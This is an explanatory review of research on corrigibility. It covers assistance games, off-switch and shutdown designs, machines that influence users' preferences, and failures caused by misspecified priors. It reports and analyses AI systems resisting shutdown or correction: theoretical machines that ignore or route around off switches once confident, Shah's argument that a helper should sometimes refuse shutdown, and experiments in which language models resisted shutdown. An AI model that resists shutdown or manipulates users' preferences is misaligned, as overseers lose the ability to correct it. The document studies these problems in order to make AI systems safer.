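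Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes a machine that pursues one goal, $u$, until it receives a signal to switch to another, $v$, without treating either goal as a fact. At the switch, the design subtracts what the machine expects to achieve under $v$ and adds what it would have expected under $u$ if the signal had failed. These adjustments cancel any gain or loss from the change, so the machine has no reason to encourage or block the signal. But it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. This design also has a fixed part, since designers must decide in advance which signals count.

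### Preferences that change

An assistance game assumes that nothing can change $\theta$, so the machine cannot change it either. But people do acquire new preferences, and Shah accepts that assistance games do not come close to dealing with this.

Russell and others have since partly relaxed the assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change between rounds. The assistant sees the human's action and, afterwards, the reward, but never the preferences. They give practical learning methods for both players that guarantee, in the long run, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation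 is false.

The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. If later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they do when a machine shapes what people want, there are proven fundamental limits to learning the best form of help.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, model this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They let $\theta$ change over time in ways that depend on the machine's actions, so two versions of the same person can judge the same action differently.

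In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure is worth $-100$ to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth $+100$. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, its total is zero after two exposures and $+100$ after three. Its best plan is therefore to convert him whenever there is time for at least three exposures.

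One remedy is to fix the target at Bob's original preferences, much as the basic assistance game does, so that the machine leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine starts, its best plan is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Asking him again periodically may not help, because by then he may sincerely say that he wants to stay as he is.

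Holding the target fixed can even push people away from the preferences it was meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could give him the motivation he lacks, but once he is a poet he will hate being one. An assistant that maximises his original preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then values each step at $-10$.

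They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each:

| What the machine maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, judged at that moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Satisfaction with everything, judged at the end | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| The person's original preferences | Bob cannot change his mind, and Derek is miserable |
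| The preferences the person would have had without the machine | The machine cannot help them improve on those, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | The machine may be able to do little or nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | The machine is less capable, and still offers clickbait |
| One set of preferences that designers judge correct | Somebody has to choose it |
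| Only plans that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | Often no such plan exists except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. It lets the machine influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the machine had done nothing. In Bob's case, the machine may only leave him alone.

These failures occur even though the analysis assumes that the machine already knows every preference the person might have and how each action would change it. Shah's patient learner could study for a thousand years and find out exactly what Bob would want before and after his conversion, but it would still need a rule for deciding whether to serve his earlier or later preferences. A designer could make this something to learn by letting $\theta$ describe a whole life, including how the person wants their future selves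 to count. That helps only if people have settled views about how their future selves should count, and a person's earlier and later selves may disagree about that too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure and govern how AI systems influence the preferences people form, instead of asking only whether the systems satisfy them. Designers would then have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best outcome will work when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises. People manage to help friends and children whose wishes change, even though they have no general theory of which wishes should count.

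## What happens to deference once the machine has finished learning

A machine in an assistance game has a reason to let people switch it off because they know what they want and it does not. Its job, however, is to find out. The more it learns, the less it gains by deferring, and a machine that can see this coming may stop deferring long before it has learned much. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. (A machine is fully updated when it expects no further evidence about people's preferences that would be worth the cost of getting it.)

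### Stay on, learn, then act

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital begins by making the case for deference. In its example, a machine thinks one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, is right, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also believes that people know, at least in practice, which function is right. If $U_2$ is right, for instance, people left to themselves will bring about an outcome $v_2$ that is fairly good according to $U_2$.

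The machine comes to favour $U_1$ and starts acting on it. Then its programmers walk towards the off switch. People who wanted $U_1$ would not do that, so the machine drops $U_1$ and gives the other two a probability of one half each. It considers five policies:

- carry on with $U_1$;
- switch to $U_2$;
- switch to $U_3$;
- maximise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$;
- shut down and let people pursue whatever they want.

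Let $u$ be the outcome the machine would reach by maximising the average. It prefers to shut down when

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

People don't have to be as capable as the machine for this to hold, because they aim at the right target while the machine has to compromise between two. Their advantage is larger when there are many possible targets, and it disappears when a compromise works well. If the only candidates are paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each would probably be better than anything people would do.

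The list leaves out a sixth policy, which is to avoid the shutdown, learn as much as possible about which function is right, and then maximise that function. The machine would then pursue a single goal, as people do, using all its ability. Scott Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them shut it down, since only they know the colour. It asks them for the colour, and once they tell it red, it no longer needs them.

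An invented example shows when the sixth policy scores highest. A machine has three possible goals, each equally likely to be the right one. It scores 1 for pursuing the right goal and 0 for either of the others. People know the right goal but are less capable, so they would score 0.6 on their own. Learning the right goal before acting lowers the machine's score by $c$.

| What the machine does | Expected score |
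|---|---|
| Guesses a goal and pursues it | 1/3 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to act | 0.6 |
| Stays on, learns the goal, then pursues it | $1 - c$ |

If the machine could only guess or shut down, it would shut down. Seeing the programmers reach for the switch might rule out one goal and raise the value of a guess to 0.5, which is still less than the 0.6 from shutting down. If the machine can also learn, it defers only when learning would lose more than 0.4 in value. A more capable machine will usually lose less by learning, so greater capability makes deference less likely.

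The score of 0.6 may be too low, because people who switch off a machine can repair it and restart it instead of managing alone. If that raised their score to 0.9, the machine would stay on only if the loss from learning were less than 0.1. But the machine would have to predict that the repaired version would do better than it could itself.

None of this contradicts the one-round theorem, because the off-switch game has no sixth policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Clark treats the lack of other sources of information as a separate condition for deference.

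### Why later certainty changes behaviour now

The machine in the example decides to stay on before it has learned anything about which goal is right. It can do this because it can calculate that staying on will be worth $1-c$ and shutting down 0.6 in all three cases.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the machine's expected future probability for each goal is still one third. But it can predict that one of the three probabilities will end up close to 1, and that it will then be able to act without help.

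Yudkowsky generalises the point on Arbital. If people can predict that a machine with all the evidence would want to run things without interference, a machine that reasons as well as they do can predict it too, and will act on the prediction from the start. He concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine with preference uncertainty will be exactly as corrigible as one that had its final utility function all along. This is convincing for the off switch, but the uncertain machine would still have reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps while it learns, which the other would not.

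Whether its resistance hurts anyone depends on whether the true goal is among the three. Suppose learning costs 0.1:

| What people really want | Machine's estimate of staying on | Actual result of staying on | Actual result of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three goals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Something else | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The machine makes the same calculation in both rows. In the first row, people are better off because the machine ignored them. Defenders of assistance games therefore blame the bad prior, as Russell did. Critics reply that a bad prior is one of the main reasons for having an off switch. Many of these critics had hoped that uncertainty would at least keep a machine with a wrong learning rule under control.

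### Making people harder to read

If learning ends deference, designers still can't preserve deference by building a machine that believes it can't learn any more about which goal is right. Arbital explains that the machine defers because it expects people to do one thing if $U_2$ is right and another if $U_3$ is right. But if people's behaviour depends on the right goal in this way, the machine can discover the goal by watching them.

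Suppose instead that people would do the same thing whichever goal was right. The machine would learn nothing from watching them. In the invented example, people who pursued one of the three goals every time would be right a third of the time, so shutting down would be no better than guessing. If people had a compromise that scored 0.6 under all three goals, the machine could carry it out itself, and because it is more capable, it could probably find one that scored 0.7.

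Designers could also make the machine uncertain about something that has no connection with human behaviour and that no observation could settle. The machine would then never have a reason to defer to people, and the uncertainty would average out, as in the coin-toss example.

This argument shows that people's knowledge cannot be both useful to the machine and permanently hidden from it, but not that the machine can learn it easily. People might be unable to explain what they want, or might discover it only by living with the results, and $c$ could then stay above 0.4 for a long time. A design that relied on this difficulty would be safe only while the machine understood people poorly.

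### Russell and Yudkowsky on "keep observing"

Russell also answered the argument about the sixth policy in his exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten. He treated it as another off-switch game, in which the robot proposes to "do nothing, keep observing". The robot will announce this and let people switch it off, unless it is already certain what they will decide, in which case it is indifferent. Russell asked what the issue is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, perhaps because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the robot can't be sure that people will allow it, and so it has a reason to defer.

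Russell made a related remark that a machine which might still learn something will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the machine can foresee that point and "will act to defend itself now".

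Russell's answer considers the machine's observing separately from what comes after it. Programmers who reach for the switch may not mind the machine watching them, but they are worried about what it will do when it has finished. They need to judge the whole plan, which is to observe and then act.

The one-round theorem also covers whole plans. A machine that was unsure whether people would be better off with its plan would have a reason to let them decide. The machine in the invented example is sure they would be. If learning lowers the plan's value by 0.1, the plan still beats shutting down by 0.3 under every goal the machine considers, so it expects any rational person to approve. By Russell's account, it is then indifferent to asking, and even a small chance that people will veto the plan by mistake gives it a reason not to ask. If they press the switch, it must conclude that they made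 a mistake. It would defer only if it took seriously the possibility that its plan, including all the learning, is worse than shutting down.

### A robot that pauses instead of switching off

Freedman and Gleave studied what happens to the one-round result when the game can last for 100 rounds. In each round the robot can act, propose a plan, do nothing or switch itself off, and nobody can force it to switch off. The robot proposes an action in the first round, and the person tells it to switch off. In the original game it would obey, because a harmful action is worse than nothing. Here it has 99 rounds left and another action to try, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next.

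Suppose the second action is equally likely to be worth $+1$ or $-1$ per round, and asking does not reduce the payoff. Switching off is worth 0. Staying on to ask is worth $0.5 \times 99$, or 49.5, because a rational person will approve the action only if it is worth $+1$.

The robot disobeys partly because the person has only two possible replies. "Switch off" can mean either "not that" or "nothing you can do will help". Freedman and Gleave therefore added a third reply, "wait", which means that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. A rational person who knows of a better action will say "wait". If the person says "switch off" instead, the robot can infer that no such action exists, so it has nothing to gain by staying on.

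The repair depends heavily on people choosing the right reply. Suppose that when the second action is good, the person says "switch off" instead of "wait" 10% of the time. After hearing "switch off", the robot still assigns a 1 in 11 chance to the action being good. Even if the person also wrongly refuses a good action 10% of the time, asking about the action has an expected value of about 8, so the robot stays on.

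Freedman and Gleave expect such mistakes to be more common in longer games, because plans that cover many rounds are hard to evaluate. People could approve only plans in which the robot asks before each small step, but an assistant that asked permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate and touch a sofa cushion would be close to useless. Small steps can also be hard to judge. Someone approving each bit a machine sent over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do.

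Freedman and Gleave regard the failures they found as mild. The disobedient robots usually paused, waited for more information or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to carry out the action that the person had rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out which degrees are safe enough. But their robots still learn from a refusal and have little to gain by acting against it, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a machine that has finished learning and sees a refusal as a mistake.

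### When a good helper should disobey

Rohin Shah accepts that a machine in an assistance game may not let people turn it off, but he doesn't see this as a fault in itself. If a toddler in a fit of anger wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared only about what was good for the toddler would not kill themselves, because that would be terrible for the child. Similarly, a helper that really understands what people want should sometimes refuse an order to shut down.

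The argument works if the helper's understanding is correct. Shah agrees that being unable to switch the machine off is bad for safety margins, since a mistake in the learning rule would then be much harder to correct. The toddler's parents also already care about the child for reasons that don't depend on how they interpret its tantrums, and the machine may lack such independent reasons. A machine with a bad learning rule would be just as confident as the parents that its judgment was better.

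Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function may still lack some crucial fact about the world, and so choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous. Suppose a car knows exactly how its passenger weighs speed against comfort but doesn't know that the bridge ahead has collapsed. If the passenger reaches for the off switch, that is still evidence, and a well-designed car would stop. Uncertainty about facts can therefore keep a machine deferential after it is no longer uncertain about preferences. However, the sixth policy applies here too if the machine can find out about the bridge some other way.

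### A machine that expects its own reasoning to fail

The most direct repair would make the machine believe what people believe when they reach for the switch, that it will get the answer wrong even after learning everything it can and that people will do better without it. Arbital explains why this is hard to build. When the machine sees people approaching the switch, it updates its beliefs and then judges that acting on them is a good idea, so it has no obvious reason to still expect them to mislead it.

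Yudkowsky compares the belief the machine would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people's decisions extremely well, has told you that he will find you. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in whichever city you finally choose. Deciding to flee is therefore evidence that you should have stayed, and vice versa. The machine would need to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong in the same way, even after allowing for this, unless the conclusion was that it should shut down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Yudkowsky is not sure that any of them leads to reasoning that designers could use.

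An ordinary prior can preserve some of the machine's reason to defer. In the example with three goals and a learning cost of 0.1, we can add a fourth possibility, with a probability of 5%, that people want something the machine will always get wrong. Staying on is then worth $-0.1$, while shutting down is still worth 0.6. People who made no mistakes would now press the switch in the fourth case and leave it alone in the others. Letting people decide is worth more than acting alone as long as they choose wrongly less than about 11% of the time, compared with a limit of zero without the fourth possibility.

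This margin shrinks as the machine learns. Each year that people seem happy with its work is evidence against the fourth possibility. If its probability falls to 0.5%, the machine will tolerate an error rate of only about 1%. Designers could prevent this by making the machine's uncertainty about the fourth possibility permanent, so that no evidence counted against it, but they would have to decide in advance how much the machine should distrust itself.

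### The shutdown problem without a request

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studies shutdown without assuming that the machine is trying to learn what people want. His shutdown problem is to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's main theorem. Suppose the machine has ordinary, consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later, and cares about interfering with the button only for the sake of the results. It will then reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. A machine that can tell good results from bad ones well enough to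 be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement than leave it, but drops it when its owner tells it to. A request to shut down can change a machine's preference in the same way, because the request is good evidence that carrying on will end badly. A machine that cares about respecting people's wishes may also object to defying an order, whatever the results. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects machines to resist shutdown in the face of catastrophe must explain why the machines would be so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them, that they would ignore even an emphatic warning.

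Like the one-round theorem, the appeal to evidence works only while the request can still teach the machine something. A fully updated machine may already have decided what people want, and may dismiss the request as panic. Thorstad's other suggestion does not need uncertainty, but designers would have to build a machine that values obedience for its own sake.

Thornley's own proposal is to remove the preference that causes the trouble. Such a machine prefers one future to another only if both last equally long. It may prefer collecting three coins to collecting two in the same number of steps, but it has no preference between a short future and a long one, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time. Cullen and colleagues (including Thornley) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between the available lengths and do as well as possible within each. The agents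 did almost perfectly at both.

Thorstad objects that the measures hide a large loss. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps and can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. The trained agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the extra steps led to a thousand coins. The design doesn't rely on uncertainty, so learning cannot weaken it. But the agent also gives up opportunities its users would want it to take.

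### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues start from an assistance game and add a rule that learning cannot override. Each of the robot's options combines a task with a choice to shut down or stay on. Shutting down earns a bonus if the person says "shut down", and staying on earns it otherwise. The rule is meant to remove the robot's reasons both to cause a shutdown and to block one.

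The size of the bonus is hard to choose. Suppose that ignoring the instruction could gain the robot up to 10 on each task. A bonus of 25 outweighs the most it could gain on two tasks, which is 20, but not on three, which is 30. A robot may have any number of tasks ahead of it, so no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but it would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 5, so good and bad ways of doing a task would score the same.

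Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares two options on whether they comply with the instruction, and compares them on the tasks only if they tie on compliance. No amount of success at a task can then make up for ignoring a shutdown instruction, but the robot can still distinguish better work from worse.

In this design, uncertainty matters only at the second level. The robot still has to learn what people want from its tasks, and it defers to them about those tasks for the usual reasons, but it complies with a shutdown instruction however much it has learned. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people don't make mistakes about this instruction, because it is so simple. They recommend building the priority in, since a robot that learned it from examples might pick up only the majority preference, for or against shutting down, and apply it everywhere.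 They leave open how to implement the design and do not analyse behaviour over time, although Thornley has noted that a machine might accept a worse outcome now to be able to manipulate the button later.

Some evidence suggests that language models resist shutdown less when they are told in words to put it first. Thorstad reports that in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

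This is far from a guarantee. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models in the experiment resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, even though developers intend the system prompt to take precedence. The models were only trying to finish some mathematics problems, so the results are weak evidence of how a machine with a strong reason to stay on would behave.

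Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, dispenses with preference uncertainty altogether. The machine has five separate utility functions, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The machine adds up its scores for approval, truth, low impact and the task, with approval weighted to outweigh the other three combined. Suppose that task results run from $-10$ to 10 with a weight of 1, and that the weights on approval, truth and low impact are 43, 22 and 21. Acting without approval lowers the approval term from $+43$ to $-43$, a loss of 86. The machine could gain at most $44 + 21 + 20 = 85$ from the other terms, so it always waits for approval. This holds even if it knows exactly what people want or thinks they are very poor judges. It also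 holds in games like that of Garber and colleagues, where private information gives an ordinary machine a reason not to ask.

Finite weights are enough here because there is only one round and the task reward has an upper limit. Over many rounds, the problem of the finite bonus returns. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of failure when the machine has learned its values imperfectly, but the theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward per round, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One of the margins can't exceed the fourth weight, and the largest reward is more than four times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, which means $\gamma$ is below one ninth. So the guarantee covers only machines that give very little weight to rewards beyond the next step or two,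 and the limit on failure gets more than nine times weaker with each additional round.

Giving shutdown strict priority also gives up the judgement that made preference uncertainty attractive. A car that is uncertain about people's preferences ignores a toddler who reaches for the off switch, while a car that puts shutdown first stops on the motorway. Nayebi proves that a machine can be fully corrigible and still do more harm than good. The proof that the shutdown-first design benefits people on average assumes that they will switch the machine off whenever they should expect it to do harm, and that an immediate shutdown is not itself harmful. Benavoli and colleagues compare the second assumption to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe if there is a qualified pilot on board. Without a pilot, something else has to bring the system to a safe stop.

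Even a rule as simple as "never resist shutdown" needs interpretation. A machine resists if it deceives its user to avoid an early shutdown, but not if it avoids one by doing its job well. Many cases fall in between, such as a machine that makes itself so useful that people can no longer manage without it. Which of these cases count as resistance depends on what kinds of influence people would accept, so applying the rule still requires information about human preferences.

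## Failures from a wrong prior over preferences

Designers give shutdown strict priority because the machine's learning rule may be wrong. For example, its list of possible preferences may leave out what people actually want. As the machine observes people, it then usually grows more certain of whichever preference on the list best predicts their behaviour, even though that preference is wrong.

### Learning when the truth is not on the list

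Suppose a shopping assistant watches its owner choose between two brands of each product, one cheaper and the other better made. It assigns a probability of one half to the owner caring only about price and one half to the owner caring only about quality. It also assumes that people pick the brand they want 90% of the time. In fact, the owner always buys the local brand, which is the cheaper one 60% of the time.

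Each choice of the cheaper brand multiplies the odds in favour of price by nine, and each choice of the better one divides them by nine. After ten choices, six of them for the cheaper brand, the odds are $9^2$, or 81 to 1. After a hundred choices, sixty of them for the cheaper brand, they are $9^{20}$ to 1, and the assistant is practically certain that its owner cares only about price. Yet the price hypothesis fits badly, since someone who cared only about price would have taken the cheaper brand about 90 times in a hundred, and almost never as few as 60. The assistant still becomes practically certain of it because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and the quality hypothesis fits even worse.

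Statisticians measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p^*(a)$ is how often the person really takes action $a$, and $p_\theta(a)$ is how often they would take it if $\theta$ were right, the divergence is

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p^*(a) \log \frac{p^*(a)}{p_\theta(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero for perfect predictions and grows as they get worse. In the example it is 0.31 for price and 0.75 for quality, so each choice raises the log odds of price over quality by 0.44 on average. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result for a finite list of hypotheses. If the observations are independent, every divergence is finite, a single hypothesis has the lowest divergence, and the prior gives every hypothesis a nonzero probability, then the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest divergence, even when all of them are false. Kleijn and van der Vaart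 (2006) proved a version for much larger sets of hypotheses in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. Such sets need extra conditions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

If the local brand were cheaper exactly half the time, neither hypothesis would be closer to the truth, but the assistant would rarely be undecided. In a hundred choices, one brand is typically chosen about eight more times than the other, which is enough to produce odds of 43 million to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. Later choices could make the assistant just as sure of the other hypothesis.

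The hypothesis that best predicts a person's behaviour may not be the one that serves them best. The owner wants local brands, and the assistant buys the right one 60% of the time by always choosing the cheaper brand. If the owner moves to a town where local brands are cheaper only 10% of the time, the assistant will get nine in ten purchases wrong. The owner would have to make about 25 purchases themselves to bring the assistant's belief that they care only about price back to even odds, and after that it would become certain that they care only about quality.

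### How much a near miss matters

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a flawed prior will contain a harmless substitute objective and whether the machine will settle on it. Russell's example was a substitute that still gives people 99.9% of the value. He measures closeness by results, so his substitute is harmless by definition. Yudkowsky replied in Astral Codex Ten that maximising the objective any currently known rule settles on would destroy everything people care about.

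In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a machine that ignores something people value does much more harm than one that gives it slightly too little weight. People value happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, equally, and limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. The best they can do is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. A machine that gives happiness 10% too much weight produces slightly too much happiness and slightly too little beauty, and people lose only 0.05% of the total. With 20% too much weight, they lose 0.18%. A machine that leaves beauty out altogether produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, a loss of 36%.

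Whether that machine still beats unaided effort depends on where people start. It lowers their total from 6 to 4.25 if they already have 3 of each, but raises it slightly if they have only 2 of each.

The errors in weight do little harm because moving a short distance from the best point loses very little value. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for agents that favour better actions without always taking the best one. The loss from acting on a nearby reward function grows with the square of the mismatch, so an error a tenth the size does a hundredth of the harm. The proof doesn't cover agents that always take the best action.

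Omissions are worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a machine's objective omits some of the features people care about, and all the features compete for the same resources, full optimisation drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Neth quotes Russell making much the same point about fixed objectives, and it applies equally to a prior in which no reward function includes beauty. Neth adds that the harm depends on how low the omitted features can go. In the example, the poorer group ends up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

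A machine can also go badly wrong when its objective omits nothing people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a machine that sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it causes one. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, for every test of average agreement, however strict, there is an objective like this that passes. They construct one by adding a very thin spike at the worst outcome to people's own value function. The test hardly ever samples the spike, but a strong optimiser finds it.

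They regard such objectives as unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well. Their result for misjudged trade-offs is less artificial. A restaurant's machine may have an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, both of which its owners care about, and still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion. They ask how many bits of information about people's preferences it takes to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent, and find that the number is at least

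$$\frac{1}{p}\, D\big(\text{safe result} \,\|\, \text{result of an arbitrary objective}\big).$$

Here $p$ is such an agent's highest chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one outcome, and $D$ is again a divergence. Suppose that safety requires a value of 0.5, that an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01 after allowing for its variability, and that $p$ is one in a million. The bound is then only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. Describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case it couldn't achieve the first.

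The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is either reveals nothing about the others or reveals something only about those in the same cluster. People's values probably have much more structure than that. A child who learns that it is wrong to hit one classmate does not need a separate lesson about each of the others. The bound also concerns an objective that has stopped changing. Marklund and colleagues list continued learning of human preferences as a possible remedy. Another possible remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises, and they prove that this can make even a little information useful.

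To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how often real learning rules produce each kind of error. Cross and colleagues note that their theorems establish only that catastrophic objectives exist, and that estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the objectives training might produce. A natural choice is a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of any particular function then depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

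The frequency of very large errors also matters, because a strong optimiser looks for extreme options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that choosing the highest-scoring options keeps helping if very large errors are rarer than very large true values. As large errors become more common, choosing this way first becomes useless and then harmful.

One test would be to let a machine search through more and more options using a learned reward, while people judged its choices. Neth cites an experiment of this type by Gao and colleagues, in which stronger optimisation of a simplified reward model eventually lowered the true score. That is evidence against assuming that small errors in the reward always do little harm, but a lower score is much less severe than the loss of everything people value.

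### A sign error that no supervisor can offset

People might accept the risk of a bad substitute if they could switch the machine off. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a series of small games in which they can't. In one, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or $-50$, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendation. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. The machine has the right probabilities for $\theta$ but does not suspect the error.

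A faulty machine therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the human says. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, people lose 50, which reduces the game's expected value by 2.5. No human strategy can make up for this. Even if everything else went perfectly, the other cases would contribute only

$$0.45 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1.45,$$

so people would still expect to lose 1.05.

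Carey then adds an option for the machine to shut down, with a payoff of 0, after it has set out on the risky path but before any harm occurs. The faulty machine still expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores an order to shut down. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey such an order, people can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine sets out on the risky path anyway. A sound machine then gets 1 and a faulty one 0, for an expected value of 0.9.

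Hard-coding fails once the machine can get around the button. In the next game there is a second route to the risky outcome, along which no shutdown order can reach the machine. The faulty machine takes it to avoid being stopped, and the loss of 2.5 returns. Carey tries several repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machine shut down as well, so the game is worth nothing.
- A reward equal to whatever the machine would have earned by continuing works if the second route has a small cost. It fails if that route offers a small gain, such as the chance to reuse the button's hardware for something else.
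- Exact indifference between the two routes leaves the machine's choice undefined. If it let the human break every such tie, it would have no autonomy in any situation where someone could shut it down.

These games are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine has the correct posterior over what people want. Such a machine overrules people only when doing so helps them on average. A more general theorem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the same assumption. Carey's faulty machine is uncertain only about $\theta$, and the risky action looks good to it under both values of $\theta$. It gives zero probability to the true reward function for $\theta = 1$, so it cannot infer that function from an order to stop. Carey notes that a mistaken prior or discount rate could cause the same failures.

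A little more uncertainty would have prevented this failure. Suppose the faulty machine had assigned a 1% probability to having the sign backwards, and expected people to order a shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time. An order to shut down would raise that 1% to about 50%. Continuing would then have an expected value of about $-11$, so the machine would stop. This supports Russell's view that the failure comes from assigning the truth a probability of zero.

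But the designers would have had to think of sign errors in advance. Carey argues that a machine that was corrigible for this reason would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. The approximations a real machine would use to reason about so many possibilities would also need to be free of bugs. People want a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed, so Carey would rather have it depend on one small module that engineers can verify. The rest of the machine would need no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

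Carey chose the 10% chance and the loss of 50 for illustration, so the games say nothing about how common such errors are.

### Missing features and surplus features

Milli and colleagues studied a less dramatic error, in which the robot has the wrong list of things people care about. In each round of their simulations, a person orders one of 10 actions and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has 10 features with random values. The person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and only the person knows the weights. The person is noisily rational with $\beta = 2$, so they often order an action that isn't the best. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. Milli and colleagues measured how often the robot obeyed, and how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeyed.

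If the robot has the right features, its advantage grows as it learns, and its obedience falls until it follows only the orders that are best. When the person is less rational, the robot has more room to improve on their orders but takes longer to learn from them.

Milli and colleagues next gave the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct ones, but still did better than one that always obeyed. This is because a robot can learn that an extra feature has zero weight, but has no weight to adjust for a missing one. When the person gives an order because of a missing feature, the robot has to treat the order as a mistake or give the wrong weight to another feature. The researchers therefore recommend erring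 on the side of too many features.

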